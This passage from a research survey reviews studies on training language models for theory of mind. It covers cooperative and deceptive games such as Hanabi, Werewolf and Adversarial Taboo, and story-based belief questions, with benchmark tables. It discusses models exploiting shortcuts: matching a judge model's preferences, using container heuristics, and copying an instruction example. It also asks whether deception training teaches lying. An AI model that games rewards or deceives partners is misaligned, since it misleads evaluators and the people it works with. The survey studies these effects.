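The researchers could test the record-keeping explanation directly, because the game program tracks exactly what each player has learned from each hint. They had o4-mini compare the notes of two untrained models, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini itself, with the program's records. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 out of 1, and o4-mini's scored 0.25. The same check on Qwen before and after training would show whether it had learned to track its partners' knowledge or just to choose better moves.

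Qwen may also have learned to match o3's ratings of moves. Those ratings can reflect o3's predictions of what a partner will infer, but Qwen can get a high rating just by learning which moves o3 rates highly in which kinds of position. The researchers compared the trained model only with its starting point, so they can't rule out that training on another task with ratings from o3 would have produced the same transfer.

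Training on Kuhn poker raised mathematics scores considerably, which suggested better general reasoning. Training on Hanabi hardly changed mathematics scores but raised guessing game scores by more than ten points, so its benefit looks more specific than better general reasoning. It could be specific to cooperation, or to making careful adjustments after feedback.

### Describing things to a partner

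In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the effect of cooperative training on theory of mind. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on seven language games. In one, Taboo, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and a partner tries to guess it. In another, the reference game, a player describes a grid of symbols so that the partner can pick it out from three. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini played the partner. In Taboo, Llama earned a reward of 1 if the partner guessed the word on the first turn, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third.

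Their tests included an average score across four social benchmarks. Two of these were SimpleToM, which tests theory of mind, and SocialIQA, the test of social common sense that Lyu and colleagues used.

| Training | Games not used in training | Social benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 24.6 | 57.2 |
| Imitating successful games | 22.5 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 57.5 |
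| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 31.8 | 58.7 |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at unfamiliar games but had almost no effect on its average score across the four social benchmarks. Imitation raised that average by about two points, but lowered it by about two points on the 70-billion-parameter version. These results give little reason to expect a gain on SimpleToM, though the average could hide one if the score on another benchmark fell.

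Another of the games, Private-Shared, measures something close to theory of mind. The model plays a customer talking to a travel agent, and the program privately asks it which details it has already told the agent. In early imitation experiments, the trained model mostly answered "no" to every question, which is right at the start of a conversation but increasingly wrong as it continues. The researchers changed the training data to correct this bias. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded the model for giving the agent the right details but, for technical reasons, not for answering the private questions. Its score on the game, which depends mainly on those questions, then fell substantially. Rewarding cooperation alone did not teach the model to keep track of what its partner knew, just as outcome rewards did not preserve the crewmates' ability to identify impostors in Among Us.

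Cooperative games have shortcuts too. In older recordings of the reference game, the describer called the target grid "Filled as T" in about 53% of the successful games, copying an example from the instructions. No grid except that example was shaped like a T, but the partner could guess correctly a third of the time, and those games counted as successes. Horst and colleagues left these recordings out of the training data.

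Taboo would also allow a fairer test of deception training than comparing Hanabi with Werewolf. Researchers could train one copy of a model on ordinary Taboo and another on Adversarial Taboo, the deceptive version that Cheng and colleagues used, keeping the words, partner and amount of computation the same.

### Conversations in which goals conflict

Other researchers train models in Sotopia, a social simulation where two characters talk, each with a goal, a background and a secret. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) rewards individual remarks and reports goal-completion scores of 8.31 out of 10 on the full set of scenarios and 7.17 on the hard ones, higher than those of every method it was compared with.

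*One Model, All Roles* also tested its training method in Sotopia. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played both characters in about 3,200 conversations, and GPT-5 scored each character at the end. The trained model then talked to the untrained one in 100 conversations. It scored higher on empathy and persuasion, and its advantage was especially large on seeking compromise. In one example, a character who wants fried chicken offers a dieting partner a trip to a salad bar the next day.

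This offer reflects what the partner wants, but not necessarily what the partner believes. A model could also learn to propose a compromise to everyone. GPT-5 supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so the model may partly have learned what GPT-5 scores highly. These conversations are also not a purely cooperative alternative to deception training, because the characters' goals usually conflict and each character has something to hide.

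*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) presents a dialogue agent with theory of mind built in, which achieved its goals in Sotopia better than the same base model without it. This suggests that theory of mind improves social performance, but, like the results from Werewolf agents with built-in belief estimates, it doesn't show that practice teaches theory of mind.

### Poker and Hanabi with the same training method

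No published study appears to train models on cooperation and on deception with equal computation and then test their theory of mind. The closest is *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, and another copy on all three. Each copy played with or against itself.

They then gave the models seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge in three settings: working alone, debating with other copies, and solving problems together. The table gives the average scores:

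| Training | Alone | Debating | Working together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three games | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The Hanabi model tied with the poker model at working together, with a score of 81.54. It should have done best of the single-game models if practice at cooperation taught something that bluffing does not. Each single-game model received 200 updates with the same number of recorded plays per update, but the computation was probably not equal, because a game of Hanabi lasts longer than a hand of Kuhn poker. Hanabi also rewarded every correctly played card, which gave the model more guidance than a win or loss at the end of a hand.

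Yuan and colleagues argue that cooperative games are still necessary, because a model trained on only the two competitive games scored 80.3 at working together, while one trained on all three games scored 82.2. But the model trained on poker alone scored 81.5, so a gap of roughly this size can arise without any cooperative training. About half of the 1.9-point gap comes from two extra correct answers in a 30-problem mathematics contest.

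The paper's best evidence for theory of mind comes from the Hanabi model's written reasoning. After a partner pointed out its only red card, the model wrote that the partner might want it to play that card. While solving a problem with another copy of itself, it wrote that its partner had left out the word that normally ends the conversation and might be unsure of its answer. Both are sensible inferences about a partner's mind, but two examples can't show how often the model reasoned this way, or whether the poker model did so just as often.

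## Training directly on questions about beliefs

A model can practise tracking beliefs without playing a game. Developers can give it a story, ask what one of the characters knows or believes, and reward it for the right answer. The model neither misleads a partner nor helps one. The reward resembles the one for naming werewolves, but the facts come from a written story, so a program can produce thousands of questions and mark the answers.

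Training directly on questions about beliefs is the simplest alternative to deception training, and it gives the model no practice in lying. Winning a deception game like Werewolf depends on beliefs only indirectly. If rewarding correct answers about beliefs doesn't teach a model to reason about them, rewarding wins at Werewolf seems even less likely to, unless strong opponents compensate for the less direct reward.

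### Rewarding the right container

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained five Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used 2,000 questions in the style of Hi-ToM, from plain facts up to third-order beliefs, and 1,200 questions from ExploreToM. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and a program scored the response:

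$$R = \begin{cases} 3 & \text{right answer in the required form} \\ -1 & \text{wrong answer in the required form} \\ -3 & \text{wrong form} \end{cases}$$

The content of the reasoning makes no difference to this score. A model earns 3 points for the right container whether it worked through what each person saw or used a trick. For comparison, Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned copies of the models on the same 3,200 questions and their correct answers, with no reasoning at all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

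| Model | Hi-ToM, untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | Fourth order, untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.3 | 70.8 | 81.0 | 23.8 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| 1.5B | 40.7 | 79.2 | 80.5 | 25.2 | 89.3 | 86.2 |
| 3B | 39.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 | 27.5 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| 7B | 52.2 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 28.8 | 82.8 | 94.0 |
| 7B, long-context version | 40.7 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 17.8 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

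After reinforcement learning, the long-context model reached 84.5% on Hi-ToM, while the much larger GPT-4o scored 69%. The smaller model also did extremely well on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data. On ToMi, another dataset it had not trained on, its score rose from 55% to 81%.

Even so, Lu and colleagues doubt that high scores like these require reasoning about mental states. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning or better in most cases, although it didn't require the models to reason. Under reinforcement learning, the smaller models largely stopped reasoning. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score nearly doubled, and the two smallest models often just repeated the answer or echoed the prompt.

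The 7B models kept writing long reasoning, which helped another model answer the questions. GPT-4o-mini answered 30.5% of the fourth-order questions correctly by itself, 91.8% when it could read the long-context model's reasoning, and 77.3% when the concluding sentence was removed from that reasoning. This is the study's best evidence of belief tracking, but GPT-4o-mini could also have gotten the answer from a passage that only contained the object's location when a certain person left, a shortcut that Zhong and colleagues later found in Hi-ToM.

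Some of the stories require a little more than that. In one, Olivia puts a tangerine in a blue pantry while Oliver, Chloe, Lily and Avery watch. Chloe then leaves for good. Oliver leaves too but comes back twice, and by his last exit the tangerine is in a red drawer. The question is where Oliver thinks Chloe thinks Lily thinks Avery thinks the tangerine is. The answer is the blue pantry, because it was still there when Chloe left. A rule based on Oliver's first exit gives the right answer and one based on his last exit doesn't, so a model has to select the right exit.

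Better general reasoning probably doesn't explain the gains from reinforcement learning, since the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning cut those scores almost to zero, perhaps because the models had learned to answer in a word or two.

These results also suggest that a high Hi-ToM score after deception training would be weak evidence of improved theory of mind. A model that scored 80% after practising Werewolf would only match a half-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 3,200 answers.

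### When harder questions become easier

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tested more strictly whether such gains carry over. They took 900 training questions from each of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each of the seven possible combinations of the three datasets. They reserved all of a fourth dataset, OpenToM, for testing, along with Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions and the FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters, such as everyone who knows a certain fact.

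The models did well on the kinds of question they were trained on. Training on Hi-ToM alone raised the Hi-ToM score from 44.4% to 82.9%, and training on FANToM alone raised the FANToM score from 27% to 91.5%. The FANToM questions offered two options, so the untrained model's score of 27%, well below chance, means it was strongly biased towards the wrong one. Losing that bias would account for part of the gain.

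Sarangi and Salam then trained further copies on particular orders of Hi-ToM question:

| Orders used in training | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| First only | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Second only | 41.7 | 67.5 | 76.7 | 70.8 |
| Fourth only | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| First to third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The untrained model generally did worse on more deeply nested questions, as people do. After training on first-, second- and third-order questions, it did best on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training, and worst on first-order ones. After training on fourth-order questions alone, it got only 35% of first-order questions right, about half its original score. A model that had learned to work out what Dan thinks, and then what Cara thinks Dan thinks, should do at least as well on first-order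 questions as on fourth-order ones.

The shortcut based on the outermost person's exit can't fully explain this, because it also gives the right answer to most of the easier questions. The model may have learned to answer with a place from early in the story. When people leave a room one by one, the answer to a nested question is usually where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left. Hi-ToM stories have five characters, and a fourth-order question names four of them, so it always includes one of the first two to leave. A first-order question names only one person, who may have left last.

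Little of the improvement carried over to other tests. On OpenToM, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when told to reason step by step. The test had about 600 questions, so each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points. A small gain is therefore possible, but it would be far smaller than the 38-point gain on Hi-ToM.

The FANToM list questions are even stronger evidence, because they concern the same kind of conversation as the training questions. A model that had worked out what each character knew should have been able to list the characters who knew a given fact. The best of the seven trained models scored 45.9%, against 43.0% for the untrained model. Telling the untrained model to reason had raised its score from 29.6% to 43.0%, a much larger gain than any of the training produced.

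### Training on cleaner stories

Zhong and colleagues reproduced this failure and found a way to reduce it. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on ExploreToM, one of the four datasets that had failed their audit for shortcuts. Its ExploreToM score rose from 62% to between 94% and 96%, depending on the training method, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%. Sarangi and Salam's model had also got worse at Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM alone. Zhong and colleagues also had a language model grade their model's written reasoning for logical consistency, and the average score fell from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 afterwards.

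They then trained the same starting model on about 2,800 questions from OpenToM, which had passed the audit. They compared supervised fine-tuning on bare answers with reinforcement learning in which the model reasoned before answering. To see whether the models relied on the relevant facts, they also made small changes to the stories, such as replacing "likes" with "dislikes", that reversed the right answer. These are the percentages of correct answers:

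| Training on OpenToM | OpenToM | OpenToM, reversed stories | ToMATO (unseen) | ExploreToM (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 46.0 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.1 | 66.0 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 81.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |

Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached only 78.7% on OpenToM, so the reasoning helped there. On ExploreToM, the model had scored slightly higher without reasoning than with it. Reasoning adds little when a simple rule gives the answers, which probably explains why plain fine-tuning did so well for Lu and colleagues, who used Hi-ToM and ExploreToM.

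The reversed stories are the most informative part of the table. A model could do well on both sets of stories and still be inconsistent, by getting different pairs wrong each time. Zhong and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest share of originally correct answers that must also have been correct after the change:

$$\frac{A_{\text{original}} + A_{\text{reversed}} - 1}{A_{\text{original}}}$$

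Suppose a model trained with reinforcement learning answers 89 of 100 original stories correctly and 81 of the reversed ones. It got only 11 originals wrong, so at least 70 of the 89 stories it got right, or 79%, must also have been right when reversed. For supervised fine-tuning, the minimum is 59%. For another set of models, trained and tested on ToMATO, the minimums are 84% with reinforcement learning and 70% with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore made the models more responsive to the facts that decide the answer than supervised fine-tuning did. However, changing "likes" to "dislikes" tests whether a model identifies what a character wants, which is easier than working out what the character has failed to see.

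The gains on unseen datasets are modest. Reinforcement learning added 2.9 points on ToMATO, while fine-tuning lowered the score by more than 10. The 9-point gain on ExploreToM is larger but harder to interpret, because a model can answer most of that dataset's questions with simple rules. The models also improved on second-order questions, which nest one belief inside another, after practising only first-order questions from OpenToM. The model trained with reinforcement learning got 74.3% of the second-order questions right, compared with 65.3% after fine-tuning and 45.7% before any training.

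The 89.1% is not directly comparable with Sarangi and Salam's 61.8%, because Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM, while Sarangi and Salam used it to test models that had not been trained on it.

Data quality may still explain why the two studies reached different conclusions. Both trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning and rewarded correct answers. All three of Sarangi and Salam's training datasets failed the audit. If a rule about containers earns full reward, training doesn't push a model to learn anything else, and that rule won't help in stories with a different structure. If no such rule works, tracking who saw what may be the easiest remaining way to earn the reward.

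The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The studies also differed in the amount of data, the learning algorithm and the range of questions, since OpenToM covers attitudes as well as locations. Training a model on ToMATO and testing it on OpenToM would be a more direct check. If it scored well above 62%, cleaner data would be the likely reason. Good results on a "clean" dataset could still come partly from a rule that the audit missed.

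### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

Another way to discourage shortcuts is to reward good reasoning directly. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Social-R1*, began with 800 difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts, and trained two small Qwen3 models on 700 of them. People answered nearly 90% of these questions correctly, while o3 and DeepSeek-R1 managed about 60% at most. The reward was

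$$R = R_{\text{form}} \times \left(w_1 R_{\text{answer}} + w_2 R_{\text{stages}} + w_3 R_{\text{content}}\right) \times R_{\text{length}}$$

GPT-4o judges $R_{\text{stages}}$, which is higher when the model picks out the social cues, interprets them, identifies the character's goals and answers, in that order. A separate model sets $R_{\text{content}}$ by checking whether each step is consistent with the story. $R_{\text{length}}$ penalises repetition and responses that are too short or too long. The weights $w$ shift during training, so the answer matters most at first and the reasoning counts for more later.

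One of the test questions shows what this training is meant to achieve. A robot called Grimmo lives underground and has never seen the sky or a human being. It spins with its arms out, and the model has to say what Grimmo is imitating. A copy trained only on correct answers wavered between a cloud and a dancer, because the story compares Grimmo to a dancer. The copy trained with all the rewards ruled out clouds, planets and dancers, since Grimmo could not have seen any of them, and chose a glowing mushroom.

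Wu and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on eight sets of questions. The table gives four of them and the overall average:

| Test | Untrained | Answer reward only | All rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| Hi-ToM | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| TactfulToM (white lies) | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| SocialIQA | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Average of all eight | 58.8 | 70.0 | 72.7 |

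No training questions came from the four tests in the table, so this is wider transfer than Sarangi and Salam found. The answer reward alone produced about 11 of the 14 points of average improvement, but about half of the improvement for the 4-billion-parameter model. Hard questions seem to have mattered at least as much as the more elaborate reward, which fits Zhong and colleagues' emphasis on data.

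The largest gain was on SimpleToM, which has questions about what a character knows and what the character will do as a result. The gain on TactfulToM, which covers why people tell white lies and is the closest of the tests to deception, was among the smallest. Every test was multiple-choice, and the study had no comparison group trained on 700 hard questions about something other than people. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reading more carefully or getting better at eliminating options.

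Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, used much less structure. They note that models often infer a character's belief correctly but fail to use it when predicting what the character will do. So before answering, the model has to write a short rule linking the belief to an action. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while she is busy. The rule could be that if Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte.

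Oh and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 on four datasets and tested them on other questions from the same datasets. Reinforcement learning with rules averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% for reinforcement learning with free reasoning and 66.7% for fine-tuning on answers. The rules also took about half as many tokens as the free reasoning. Models taught to imitate ready-made rules scored only 61.4%, so the rules helped when the model had to find ones that led to correct answers.

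The advantage over free reasoning averaged about 12 points on Hi-ToM and 11 on ToMi, but only 4 on BigToM and 2 on OpenToM. Hi-ToM and ToMi both have known shortcuts, and BigToM is the dataset that includes questions about actions like Noor's. If the rules mainly helped models connect beliefs to actions, one would expect nearly the opposite pattern. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward depends on whether a rule is present and the answer is right, but not on whether the rule makes sense or the model used it.

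### What a prompt can draw out

Some of the ability these studies reward may already be present before training. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) improved models' answers with a two-step prompt called SimToM. The model first rewrites the story to include only what the character knows, then answers the question from that version. For Sally, the rewritten story would leave out Anne moving the marble. The method helps some models less than others. Zhong and colleagues tried it on OpenToM with Qwen2.5-7B, and the score rose only from 46.4% to 49.7%.

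In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) tried an even simpler method, starting the model's answer with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes" and letting it continue. They replaced "Sally" with the name of the character the question was about. On first-order questions from ToMATO, this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 54.9% to 67.5%. Starting the answer with "Let's think step-by-step" instead raised it to 64.0%, so most of the gain came from getting the model to reason at all. The 70-billion-parameter version, which already scored 81.4%, gained less than two points.

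On second-order questions, the smaller model improved by about 18 points on both true and false beliefs, so the gain can't come just from a preference for false-belief answers. The researchers achieved it without changing the model. Prompts are an important comparison for any training method, including deception training, because training may only teach a model to do without being prompted what a one-sentence prompt could have got it to do.

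### From stories to conversations

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether getting better at answering questions about stories also makes a model better to talk to. They rewrote the stories so that one character became "I", then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them with Lu and colleagues' reinforcement learning method. They also tried prompting the model to consider what the user knows and wants before replying.

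The models then took part in conversations of several turns. In some, they solved problems or edited documents with a simulated user, and in others they offered counselling or emotional support. In a separate study, 100 people talked to the models about a personal problem and ranked the replies.

| Measure | Untrained | Reinforcement learning on stories | Perspective-taking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
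| ToMi, first-person version (%) | 60.5 | 80.6 | 58.0 |
| Problem-solving with a user (%) | 71.4 | 70.8 | 69.9 |
| Counselling (average rating) | 7.37 | 7.38 | 7.49 |
| Emotional support (average rating) | 7.45 | 7.39 | 7.53 |
| How often people ranked it first (%) | 19.2 | 11.3 | 23.2 |

Training on stories raised the ToMi score by 20 points but did not measurably improve the conversations. The prompt slightly lowered the ToMi score but led to small but statistically significant improvements in both kinds of support conversation. Anyone using a story-based test to choose a method for these conversations would therefore have picked the wrong one. The people in the study had no significant preference for any version. Gong and colleagues got similar results when they used prompts and supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o, although its ratings for counselling and support improved more.

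Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing belief training in live interaction, and its result counts against the idea that higher scores on belief questions bring better understanding of users. But the training stories came from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, so better data might give a different result. A rule about containers learned from such stories would not help a model in a conversation about someone's job. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their own models only on written questions, so nobody yet knows whether models trained on cleaner stories would do better with people.

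Training on conversations may be more promising than training on stories. In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, the Sotopia agent proposes what the other speaker may be thinking, the researchers simulate how the conversation would continue, and the agent learns from the proposals that best help it achieve its goal. This training rewards useful guesses about the other speaker, even if they are false. Just prompting a model to write down mental states between turns also helped considerably. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) also trains on conversations, using simulated users whose mental states are known, but measures the results on benchmarks rather than with live users.

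Training on belief stories may also affect how a model treats people, even though the training doesn't reward lying. After reinforcement learning, the ethical conduct ratings of Gong and colleagues' Llama model fell by 0.35 points in counselling and 0.40 in emotional support. These ratings don't measure deception. The three-year-olds whom psychologists taught about mental states began to lie once a game rewarded it, but none of the studies that trained models on belief stories tested whether their models would also lie when rewarded for it.
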